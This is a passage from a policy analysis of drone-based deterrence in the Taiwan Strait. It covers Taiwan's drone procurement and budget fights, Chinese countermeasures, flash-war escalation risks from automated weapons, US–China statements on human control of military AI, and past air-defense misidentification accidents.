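Hormuz suggests how China could use the same weapons. Hanacek and Richards observe in *Asymmetric Spending* that attackers can stop ships without sinking them if owners, insurers or crews decide the trip isn't worth the risk. A few Chinese drones or mines near Kaohsiung might deter ships bound for Taiwan in this way. But Curlee notes that mines blocking Taiwan's ports could also get in the way of a Chinese invasion fleet.

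Kasapoglu argues in *Taiwan's Hormuz Option* that Taiwan can learn from both Iran and Ukraine. The Ukrainian example fits deterrence by denial, because Ukraine attacked the ships blockading it. Iran's attacks on tankers were closer to punishment, since they could not stop American bombers. If Taiwan attacked merchant ships bound for China, it would be copying Iran and would also scare off ships that it needed itself.

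### Winning at sea without deterring the war

Ukraine's USVs could not have deterred the Russian invasion, because Ukraine built them afterward. Even a large fleet built earlier might not have deterred Moscow, since most Russian troops came by land. China would have to bring its army by sea, so a similar fleet should do more to deter Beijing.

Ukraine came closest to deterrence in the Black Sea in the first weeks of the war. Russian landing ships cruised off Odesa but never put troops ashore. Ukraine's mines in the approaches and the threat of missiles probably discouraged a landing. But the Russian army had also stalled at Mykolaiv, on the road to Odesa, so a landing force would have had no troops to link up with.

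Iran is a better test of deterrence before a war, and its deterrence failed. Its missiles, mines and boats were well known, and it had threatened to close Hormuz for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly warned Trump that Iran might do so if he attacked. Trump discounted the warning, expecting Iran to give in first and thinking the American military could reopen the strait if it didn't. The weapons worked roughly as the Joint Chiefs had feared. Because Iran was mainly threatening punishment, its failure to deter the attack is weaker evidence against a defense that could stop the attack itself.

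Ukraine also had time that Taiwan may not have. Its first USV attacks came months after the invasion, and it took roughly another year to make the boats reliable and use them effectively in packs. The land war was still undecided, so the navy could learn by losing boats. An invasion of Taiwan could succeed or fail within weeks, so Taiwan would need working weapons and trained crews from the start.

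The Chinese military writers whom Cheung and Au cite take the Black Sea seriously. They praise USVs as a way for small, cheap forces to beat large, expensive ones, and worry about swarms attacking China's own coast. But they are mostly engineers and academics, and nobody outside Beijing knows how much of their work reaches Xi Jinping. Curlee points out that Xi has purged much of the senior military command, including the officer who would have run a campaign against Taiwan. Their replacements may be less willing to tell him that a crossing could fail.

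## China's countermeasures and Taiwan's production

Most of Taiwan's drones are still plans, and Chinese leaders would know this if their advisers were honest. Denial can deter Beijing only if the weapons exist, enough of them would survive Chinese countermeasures, and Chinese leaders believe that enough would survive.

### What Taiwan has and what it has funded

Estimates from 2025 put Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine made roughly 4.5 million in 2025. Taiwan doesn't need that many, because it wouldn't have to supply a front of more than 1,000 km for years, as Ukraine does. But under a blockade Taiwan would fight mainly with what it had already stockpiled.

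Taiwan has raised its military drone targets since missing a much smaller one. In 2022 the government set out to buy 3,200 military drones from Taiwanese firms by mid-2024. It fell short, buying only about 1,000 in the first half of 2024, according to Kessler's *Can Taiwan Build Drones*, a September 2026 survey of the industry. In October 2025 President Lai Ching-te's government aimed for 48,750 military drones by 2027, and by January 2026 the goal had grown to about 200,000.

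Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, has several designs past the prototype stage. The Chien Hsiang, which looks much like Israel's Harpy, has the longest range. Its second version can reportedly fly 1,000 km, but the government planned to buy only about 200. The institute's explosive boat, the Kuai Chi, fits in a shipping container and reportedly passed its tests in August 2025. Taiwan's navy requires a range of at least 44 km from the boats it buys. A boat with the minimum range would barely enter the outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan, which starts 40 km from the beach. They asked for boats that could travel about 750 km.

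Funding has been the main obstacle in 2026. The opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party hold a majority in the legislature and have repeatedly rewritten the government's plans.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on drones |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | The legislature passes NT$780 billion of the Cabinet's NT$1.25 trillion special defense budget | Pays for American weapons, including some drones, but not for Taiwanese-made drones |
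| June 18 | The Cabinet proposes a separate special budget of NT$210 billion | Would buy 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 explosive boats by the end of 2031 |
| August 14 | The legislature passes the ordinary 2026 budget, 266 days late | Includes NT$63.4 billion of drone-related spending, much of it apparently for civilian drones |
| August 27 | The legislature passes the opposition's drone act instead of the Cabinet's bill | Sets aside NT$40 billion a year for six years, subject to yearly approval |
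| September 3 | The Cabinet proposes a supplementary budget | Would spend NT$55.9 billion, mainly on more than 40,000 attack drones and 600 reconnaissance drones for 2027 |

The opposition said it had cut the May budget to prevent corruption and because the government hadn't explained how it would spend the money, according to Breaking Defense's *Taiwan's parliament passes pared back supplementary defense budget* (2026). The ruling Democratic Progressive Party accused the opposition of helping China. Kessler thinks the opposition does worry that contracts would go to the ruling party's friends, but that it also wants to make the government look incompetent.

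The August act was a partial compromise. Its sponsors added the three types of drone and boat that the military wanted at the last minute, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). But the act only authorizes spending, and the legislature must still approve the money each year. Taipei Times (2026) warned on the eve of the vote that the government might not be able to spend any of it until 2028 unless the Cabinet asked for a supplementary budget. The Cabinet requested one a week later, but the legislature still had to approve it. The Cabinet also had not yet decided whether the premier would countersign the act, which is required for it to take effect, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026).

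Each side has a good argument about how to buy drones. The Kuomintang prefers yearly budgets because drone technology changes so fast that a six-year order could be obsolete on delivery, and Ukraine's experience supports this. Wellington Koo, the defense minister, argues that companies won't build production lines without steady demand, as Taiwan Security Monitor explains. Taiwan could do both by signing long contracts for airframes, engines and factory capacity while choosing software and seekers each year. The present arrangement risks the drawbacks of both methods, since companies have no guaranteed orders and months of political argument delay each purchase. Delay also lengthens the time in which Beijing might prefer to act, before the drones arrive.

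### What a Taiwanese drone costs

The military has not published a price for each type, but the budgets put an upper limit on the average price of an attack drone. If the whole NT$210 billion (about $6.6 billion) went to the 208,200 attack drones, they would average about $32,000 each. The true average must be lower, because the money also had to buy the reconnaissance drones and boats. That limit is far below the roughly $220,000 at which a long-range drone stops being better value than a Harpoon. But the average covers several sizes of drone, and the government has not said how many could reach ships 80 km away.

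American drones look more expensive. The May budget includes $1.1 billion for 478 Altius-600 reconnaissance drones and 1,554 of the larger, explosive Altius-700M, an average of about $540,000 each. Such packages often include launchers, training and spare parts, so the drones themselves may cost much less. If they don't, an Altius-700M would have to do considerably better than a Geran to be a better buy than a Harpoon. According to Taipei Times (2026), Kuomintang lawmakers also doubt that it works well enough, citing crashes in tests and reports from Ukraine that jamming disrupts Altius drones.

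Taiwan also pays more because it wants to keep Chinese parts out of its weapons, since Chinese firms could tamper with the parts or stop selling them. Suppose non-Chinese parts tripled the price of a $450 FPV drone with terminal guidance to $1,350. If 75% of these drones hit, each hit would cost $1,800, which is still less than Ukraine pays with cheap unguided drones that hit 15% of the time. The extra cost is small compared with the value of a landing craft worth millions, but a fixed budget would buy only a third as many drones. The economy ministry will decide under the August act which suppliers count as trustworthy, so its decisions will strongly affect how many drones Taiwan gets.

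Software is another weakness. Taiwanese companies can make airframes, but Kessler expects the military to keep relying on Western software. Limited airspace and strict rules have also made flight testing hard, and the August act would require at least three new test sites within a year. Chung's *Taiwan military budgets US$32 million drone tech amid Beijing's pressure* reports that Taiwan's armaments bureau is to spend a little over NT$1 billion from 2026 to 2028 on flying without satellite navigation, resisting jamming and improving batteries. Drones need these features to reach a fleet protected by jamming. The spending is about half a percent of the NT$210 billion the Cabinet wanted for the drones and boats, though individual contracts may pay for more of this work.

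### What Replicator delivered

American commanders want cheap drones partly because they are short of missiles. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile costs about $3 million, takes two years to build and fits only two types of aircraft, according to the Belfer Center. In wargames, American forces have run out of long-range munitions within the first week of a war over Taiwan.

By late 2024, the Pentagon had awarded Replicator contracts to more than 30 companies. The few systems it publicly named included the Switchblade 600, the Altius-600 and the C-100, a quadcopter with a range of just over 10 km. Hicks had promised thousands of systems by August 2025, but press reports at the time put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon moved the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A later program, Drone Dominance, aims to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones, but these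 are mostly short-range weapons for ground troops and could help in the strait only if they were already on Taiwan when fighting started.

The Pentagon has not said how many longer-range systems it has or where it keeps them. The Belfer study assumes that American intelligence would notice preparations for an invasion in time to move drones forward, but concedes that the United States could deploy few of them if the warning came late. It also says commanders need detailed plans for where to put the weapons and what to attack with them, because production could stall without such plans.

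### How China could stop the drones

Chinese officers and engineers have spent years studying how to defeat drone swarms. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the American research organization CNA, finds that they divide the task into detecting the drones, disabling them electronically, destroying them physically, and hiding from them. Chinese experts who wrote about Hellscape also recommended better intelligence, shipborne lasers, and attacks on American supply lines.

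Jamming is the cheapest countermeasure and the one China has prepared most thoroughly. Chinese doctrine calls for jamming satellite navigation and communications at the start of a war, which would leave most of Taiwan's drones dependent on their onboard software. But a fleet needs radar to see incoming drones, and a radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. The Chien Hsiang has a passive seeker that detects radar signals, so Chinese captains would have to choose between leaving their radars on to see the attack and turning them off to hide from it. Taiwan plans to have only a small stock of these weapons, which limits how much pressure they could apply.

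Missiles and guns can stop drones that jamming does not, but ships carry limited ammunition. The Belfer study counts 25 modern Chinese destroyers with 64 launch cells each and eight cruisers with 112 each, or nearly 2,500 cells. Some of these cells hold weapons for attacking ships, submarines or land targets. If half the cells held one air-defense missile each, and crews fired two missiles at every target, the 33 ships could engage about 620 drones and missiles before running out of air-defense missiles. That is enough for four of the 150-weapon raids that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe.

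China has many other warships, some cells can hold several small missiles, and ships could return to nearby ports to reload, so the real limit is higher. Guns cost far less to fire, but they reach only a few kilometers and each can engage only one target at a time.

Lasers would ease the ammunition problem, since a ship can keep firing one as long as it has power and cooling. But a laser needs time to destroy each target. Suppose one can damage a drone 5 km away, needs five seconds to burn through it and takes two more to aim at the next. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h would take 100 seconds to cover 5 km, so one laser could stop about 14. Six drones from a salvo of 20 would get through, though a second laser would probably stop them. A Harpoon covers the same distance in about 20 seconds, so the laser could engage three at most. Haze, rain and sea spray, all common in the strait, also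 weaken the beam.

High-power microwave weapons disrupt a drone's electronics and can hit several drones with one pulse. According to the Belfer study, Chinese versions can destroy small drones near the forces they protect. Their range is short because the energy spreads out, so a drone twice as far away receives only a quarter as much. Manufacturers can also shield a drone's electronics, though this adds weight and raises the price. Microwave weapons would be better suited to protecting a single large ship than a convoy spread over many kilometers. Their crews would also have to avoid damaging friendly equipment nearby.

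China could also attack drones before they launch. Taiwan's factories are in known locations, and one state institute designs most of its attack drones, so missile strikes could stop production on the first day. Strikes on ports and airfields would stop imports of parts. These attacks would do little to drones already hidden around the island, which is another reason for Taiwan to buy drones early and store them in many places. Attacks on American supply lines would mainly hurt Paparo's version of the plan and would bring the United States fully into a war that Beijing would presumably prefer to keep short and local.

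The PLA's own swarms may be the most dangerous countermeasure, because they could hunt Taiwan's launch crews as Russia's Rubicon unit hunted Ukraine's. Ditter finds that the PLA is developing swarms for both an amphibious assault and a blockade. In 2020 a state-owned electronics company tested a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and in May 2021 it tested a launcher for up to 200. Launching many drones together doesn't prove that they can divide up targets or adjust when some are lost, and a Chinese air force professor called the 2021 test only a step toward a "true swarm." Chinese drones would also have to cross at least 130 km of sea, or launch from ships and aircraft that Taiwan could attack. But Taiwan's drone defenses are immature, and Kessler reports flaws in the command system that Taiwan's military is still developing to coordinate them.

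### What Chinese writers say about Hellscape

Ian Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026), a study for the U.S. Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, provides the most direct evidence about whether Beijing believes in the plan. It collects Chinese reactions to Hellscape and Replicator from official statements and the work of military and defense-industry specialists.

A spokesman for China's defense ministry said that the plan's American advocates "should prepare to burn in hell." China's main military news outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" that was unable and unwilling to defend Taiwan, and predicted that all of Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived.

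The specialists are much more respectful. Many accept the central idea that large numbers of cheap drones can decide battles, and some consider it key to the future of war. They discuss how the plan could change the balance of power around Taiwan and how the PLA should respond. Easton concludes that Communist Party authorities find the ideas worrying but are probably not convinced that the Americans have made them work.

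Some Chinese observers think Hellscape is also a strategic ploy to weaken Beijing's determination to use force and make China spend heavily on countermeasures, so that it is always reacting to American moves. They are largely right about the purpose, which Hicks stated openly. The threat can still work even if Chinese leaders understand its purpose, because a government can recognize an attempt to frighten it and still see that its ships would sink. But if they conclude that the plan is mainly talk, they may discount even the parts that are real.

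The writers' jobs could explain both the scorn and the respect. A spokesman would belittle the plan regardless, while an engineer who develops shipborne lasers has good reason to treat drones as a serious threat, because the threat justifies the research. So China could produce this mixture of writing whether or not its leaders were worried.

Military planners also prepare for dangers that they consider unlikely. According to Wuthnow's *Taming the Hegemon* (2025), PLA analysts have assumed for decades that the United States would intervene over Taiwan, even as Chinese observers increasingly saw American power in relative decline. He attributes the assumption to prudent planning. The specialists' interest in Hellscape may also be prudent planning. Their writing shows which Chinese institutions have studied the problem and which answers they favor, but not how Xi Jinping would weigh their warnings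 against his reasons for wanting Taiwan.

The PLA's purchases and training would be better evidence, because they cost money and take time away from other training. Fitting lasers, guns and jammers to its landing craft and the civilian ferries it plans to use would suggest that commanders expected drones to reach them. Repeated rehearsals of a crossing under massed drone attack would suggest the same. Even then, the preparations might mean either that Chinese leaders feared the drones or that they had found a way to counter them.

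Chinese officials' scorn focuses on whether the United States would come to Taiwan's aid and whether Taiwan's forces would survive long enough to fight. Taiwan can respond to both doubts by owning the drones itself and showing that its crews can survive. But the public record in 2026 weakened Taiwan's case. Beijing could see the 266-day budget delay, lawmakers' complaints about crashing Altius drones, and the government still asking for money in September.

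American autonomous weapons have an additional credibility problem. The Belfer study points out that Washington would struggle to prove it had ordered its weapons to attack any Chinese ship that crossed a certain line. If Chinese commanders suspected a bluff, they might test the line a little at a time.

### Whether the drones are driving an arms race

The Belfer study predicts an arms race in both autonomous weapons and defenses against them, which could favor Beijing. It also predicts that China will gain by paying less attention to international law. China has an industrial advantage in such a race. It had 3.29 million registered civilian drones at the end of 2025, and one Chinese company, DJI, has about 70% of the world market, Kessler reports.

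China was already building drones before Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. Chinese engineers began work on uncrewed aircraft in the 1960s. In 2018 the state aircraft maker set a goal of reaching a world-class level in drone technology by 2035. The five-year plan of March 2021 called for "intelligentized" weapons, which an official explanation linked to drones and swarms, and Ditter dates China's period of rapid drone development from that year. Both swarm tests also came before Replicator.

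These dates rule out Replicator as the cause of China's program, but American drones had already influenced it. Ditter found that Chinese writers wanted to speed up partly because they saw American advances as a threat, and that they described China as having lagged behind. The wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine gave them further reason to speed up. The PLA also wants swarms to help it invade, which would be a reason to buy them even if Taiwan had no drones.

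Testing the Belfer prediction would require knowing whether Chinese spending grew faster after 2023 than China had already planned. Ditter cites a company's financial report that forecast that military drone purchases would grow from about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 to more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) by the end of the five-year plan. But the forecast assumes that China spends the same share of its defense budget on drones as the United States does, so it can't be used to tell whether China is reacting to American purchases. Taiwan's planned NT$40 billion a year, about $1.3 billion, would nearly equal the forecast for the whole PLA, although Chinese factories would produce more drones for the same money.

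Of China's military programs, its countermeasures are the most likely to be a reaction to Taiwanese and American drone plans. China would have little use for a laser on a landing ship if no one planned to attack the ship with drones. But the wars in Ukraine and the Red Sea have given every navy a reason to buy such defenses, so even the countermeasures are only partly a response to Taiwan and the United States.

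China could not offset Taiwan's drones one for one by building more of its own, because extra Chinese drones would protect its transports only if they found Taiwan's launch crews before the crews fired. Guns, jammers and lasers on the transports would protect them directly, so an arms race would favor China if it could install these defenses for less than Taiwan would have to spend on extra drones to overcome them.

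## Machine speed, uncrewed losses and human control

When a warship has only a few seconds to stop a drone, its captain can't approve each shot, so better defenses against drones tend to be more automated. If both sides in the strait rely on such defenses, they could start what Paul Scharre called a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

### From flash crash to flash war

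The usual model for a flash war is the stock-market crash of May 6, 2010, which American regulators reconstructed in a joint report that September. An investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to share prices, at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The extra volume made the first program sell faster, which pushed prices down further. A five-second pause in trading stopped this feedback loop.

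No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Each followed a rule that made sense alone, and the trouble came from the combination.

Weapons could interact in the same way. Suppose a Chinese and a Taiwanese battery each hold 100 missiles and automatically answer every incoming missile with two, and one fires a single missile by mistake. The volleys grow from 1 missile to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Neither side then has enough missiles to double again, and two smaller volleys empty both launchers. If each battery fired only one missile for every two that came in, the exchange would end with the first shot. But neither government could predict the outcome, because neither would know the other's rule.

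The example also shows where the analogy fails, because a trading program can buy and resell all day but a battery runs out of missiles. Missiles also take time to arrive, and one flying at a Harpoon's speed needs nearly nine minutes to cross 130 km. If the software fires back only after missiles land, the nine volleys take more than an hour, which gives officials time to switch it off. If it fires back as soon as it detects a launch, all 200 missiles could be in the air before the first one hits. What triggers a response therefore matters more than how fast the computers are.

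At close range there is no such delay. Two swarms 1 km apart would meet in less than 40 seconds at 100 km/h.

The market comparison understates the danger in one respect, because the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Share prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour, and the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Leaders can also lose control of a fight without losing control of the war, because they still have to decide whether to send more drones after two swarms destroy each other. They lose control of the war only if software can start the next fight too. Taiwan's stored drones cannot do that, but weapons already switched on when a crisis begins could, such as armed patrol drones, underwater vehicles and automatic guns on ships that sail close together.

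Military officers can act without political approval even when no autonomous weapons are involved. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and the United States came close to bombing the missile sites in response. Because the American response was not automatic, President Kennedy had time to hold back.

### Wargames with autonomous forces

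For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which players commanded autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. They chose different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict.

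A government can hand control to a machine to signal that it accepts the risk of a fight it can't stop, much as Schelling recommended. But an opponent can't see a change in software settings and may not believe an announcement made in the middle of a crisis.

RAND called the work exploratory, and its results come from a single game. Wargames can't run future combat software, so people decide how the machines behave. The result therefore shows that speed can lead to escalation, but not how often it would.

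A later experiment gave less cause for concern. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games as a randomized trial, varying how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy, and that players generally tried to combine several kinds of pressure whatever the rival's AI could do.

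The two findings are compatible. The CSIS games tested whether a rival's AI changes the strategy people choose in a crisis, while the trouble in RAND's game came from the speed of the weapons. Leaders might plan calmly and still lose control of a fight once it starts. Finding no effect is also weaker evidence than finding one, since a trial can miss a small or rare effect.

### When nobody is on board

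The best evidence against the escalation argument concerns how governments respond when a drone is shot down. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expected them to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew because they would see less need to weaken the enemy's forces and would be less angry.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this by randomly splitting 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same.

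| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to send forces to the wreck | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the aircraft, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. A separate survey of 158 American officers had a similar result. Choosing from five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike, the officers favored milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot was rescued in the scenario, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

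The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one threatened to use force after any future attack. But as one team put it, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

In real cases, states have mostly responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months.

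On June 20, 2019, during a period of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. The World (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone, and President Trump said it would have made a "big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack, but it also came close to launching air strikes. Trump said he called them off ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. The lack of a crew made restraint easier, but a different president or a lower estimate of Iranian deaths might have led to strikes.

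Losing a crewed aircraft doesn't always lead to strikes either. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and Washington sent a large naval force but didn't attack.

Lin-Greenberg studied attacks on unarmed aircraft. In the Taiwan Strait, his findings apply much better to surveillance drones and uncrewed patrol boats, which either side might lose before a war, than to the drones in Hellscape. Those drones would attack ships with hundreds of people aboard, and the lack of a pilot would give Beijing no reason to react mildly to a sunken troopship. Lin-Greenberg's players were also all American. A Chinese commander who lost a drone over water that Beijing regards as its own might see the loss as an insult to sovereignty.

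The same restraint can weaken deterrence. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. If uncrewed American boats took over patrols from destroyers, China could sink one and expect only a protest. China knows that sinking a destroyer would probably start a war. The West Berlin garrison similarly had deterrent value because its soldiers could die in an attack.

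### More incidents, each less dangerous

Critics can accept all of Lin-Greenberg's results and still expect drones to make war more likely, because governments will send them where they wouldn't risk a crew, and opponents will shoot at drones more freely. Lin-Greenberg argued in the abstract of an earlier version of his paper that drones make the use of force more frequent but limit escalation. Another of his wargames showed that leaders might be more willing to attack a drone if they expected no retaliation.

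Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces the risk of serious fighting depends on how much more common shootdowns become and how often each kind escalates, and nobody has those numbers. Suppose that one in 50 shootdowns of a crewed aircraft leads to serious fighting, but only one in 500 shootdowns of a drone does. Drones would then reduce the risk as long as shootdowns became less than ten times as common. A tenfold rise is conceivable in the Taiwan Strait, because Chinese aircraft, ships and drones already operate around the island almost every day and Taiwan has so far avoided shooting at them.

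The calculation also assumes that earlier incidents don't affect later ones, which Lin-Greenberg gives reasons to doubt. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with a small fleet. Taiwan would reach that point long before China. A team that protests the first shootdown and threatens force if there is another also makes the second incident more dangerous.

In his later book, described in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder." These extra steps give governments more ways to respond without killing anyone, but they also give an ambitious government more ways to apply pressure, which China already does in small steps.

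### Limits that work without a link

Three kinds of control could keep autonomous weapons tied to human decisions, and jamming affects each of them differently.

Human activation means that a person decides when to launch. The weapon needs no link to that person afterward, so jamming doesn't undo the decision. But the person needs information to make it, and a crew in the hills with a dead radio has to launch on its own judgment or hold fire while the fleet passes.

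Time and area limits restrict a drone after launch. It attacks only inside a box on the map and shuts itself down after a set period. Both limits work under jamming if the drone can tell where it is, but they make the drone less effective when its information about the target is old. While a drone flies 80 km to the fleet, a ship can move about 12 km in any direction, so the box has to cover roughly 600 km² to be sure of containing the ship. If the report of the fleet's position is half an hour old at launch, the box grows to about 2,800 km². A commander must then choose between a bigger box with more neutral ships in it and a smaller one that the target may have left. China could also exploit a known time limit by using decoys to draw an early launch and holding back its transports until the drones shut down.

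Recall means ordering a weapon to stop after launch. Jamming can block the order, so designers have to choose what a drone does when it loses the signal. If it attacks only while it receives a signal to continue, China can disarm it with a jammer. If it attacks unless it receives a signal to stop, jamming prevents recall and leaves China's own forces under attack. Hellscape needs the second design in its outer layer, where recall works only until the link fails. After that, the time limit has to end the attack.

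An aerial drone that loses contact can keep operating for only a few hours before its fuel runs out. Armed vehicles waiting on the seabed are a harder case because they may stay in place for days, and radio barely penetrates seawater, so they are out of contact even when nobody is jamming. If Taipei and Beijing agreed to a ceasefire, a vehicle that had not received the order to stop could sink a ship the next morning. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines addressed a simpler form of this problem by forbidding drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control. An hour would be far too short for a weapon meant to wait for an invasion, but such a weapon could still be designed to expire after a longer period. Crews would then have to replace expired weapons, perhaps under fire.

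The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves commanders considerable room to choose among such limits. A government could also limit how its weapons respond to an opponent's weapons, for example by forbidding software to answer a launch before anything has hit, or to return more fire than it received. In the missile example, either rule would slow or stop the exchange, but it would put the defender at a disadvantage if the attack were real.

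### What Washington and Beijing have said

China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to join a non-binding pledge that contained a similar promise. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted it. The pledge also covered other military uses of AI, so China may have objected to something else in it. Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit in the series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives China's explanation of its own "human-centered" approach.

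Little happened between the US and Chinese governments for a while. In May 2026, CNAS, the think tank that published the *Hellscape* report, urged Trump to join Xi Jinping in reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons and to leave the details to working-level experts (CNAS, 2026). At a summit in Washington that September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026). Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026).

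Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of the meeting differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He referred to AI as "SI," for super intelligence, the administration's term for it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention its military use. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report does not mention military use either, and lists superintelligence with farm products and energy among the fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

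AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent at length, and his own wording also changed during the interview. The differences matter for a drone that a person launches but that then finds a ship to attack on its own.

| Who | Wording | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "always" involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden, if choosing a ship counts as a decision |
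| Bessent | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Depends on whether sinking a ship is a major action |
| Bessent | No major operation "launched without a human being involved" | Allowed |
| Xi, in Xinhua's account | AI "always remains under human control" | Depends on whether control has to last after launch |

A television interview is a poor source for treaty language, and Bessent may have meant the same thing by all three versions. The public record doesn't show whether Xi agreed to more in private than Beijing published or Bessent turned a general remark into an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software.

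The September agreements look more useful against a flash war. If automatic weapons exchanged fire by mistake, officers with a working line to each other could use the minutes between volleys to explain the error and shut the systems off. But Taipei has no part in these agreements, and Horowitz's proposed incidents agreement has the same gap.

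## Mistaken targets in invasion, blockade and grey-zone encounters

A war could also start or spread because a weapon, or the person controlling it, mistakes an airliner for a fighter or a ferry for a troopship. The danger depends as much on what else is nearby as on the weapon. A drone that attacks every ship it finds would hit few bystanders in the middle of an invasion fleet, but on an ordinary day in the Taiwan Strait almost every ship it hit would be harmless.

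### The accident record

Weapons that choose which ships to attack have hardly any combat record. But crews have used automated air defenses for decades, and investigators have closely studied accidents involving these systems.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed along a commercial route with its civilian transponder on. But sailors told the captain the plane was descending toward the ship. One had also linked it to a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, probably after picking up a signal from another aircraft at the airport. The captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew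 to misread their screens.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after people trusted faulty software. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, the Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On April 2, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its interceptors hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without realizing that the system was set to fire automatically.

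On January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Iran had not closed its airspace to civilian flights. Iranian investigators said that the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, which put its bearings off by 107 degrees and made an airliner leaving the city appear to be flying toward the city. They said the operator tried to report the target, could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. Canada and Ukraine have questioned parts of this account.

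On December 22, 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier the cruiser was escorting in the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The ship had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones, and its crew mistook the jet for another missile. Navy investigators blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, along with sailors who did not press their doubts with the captain.

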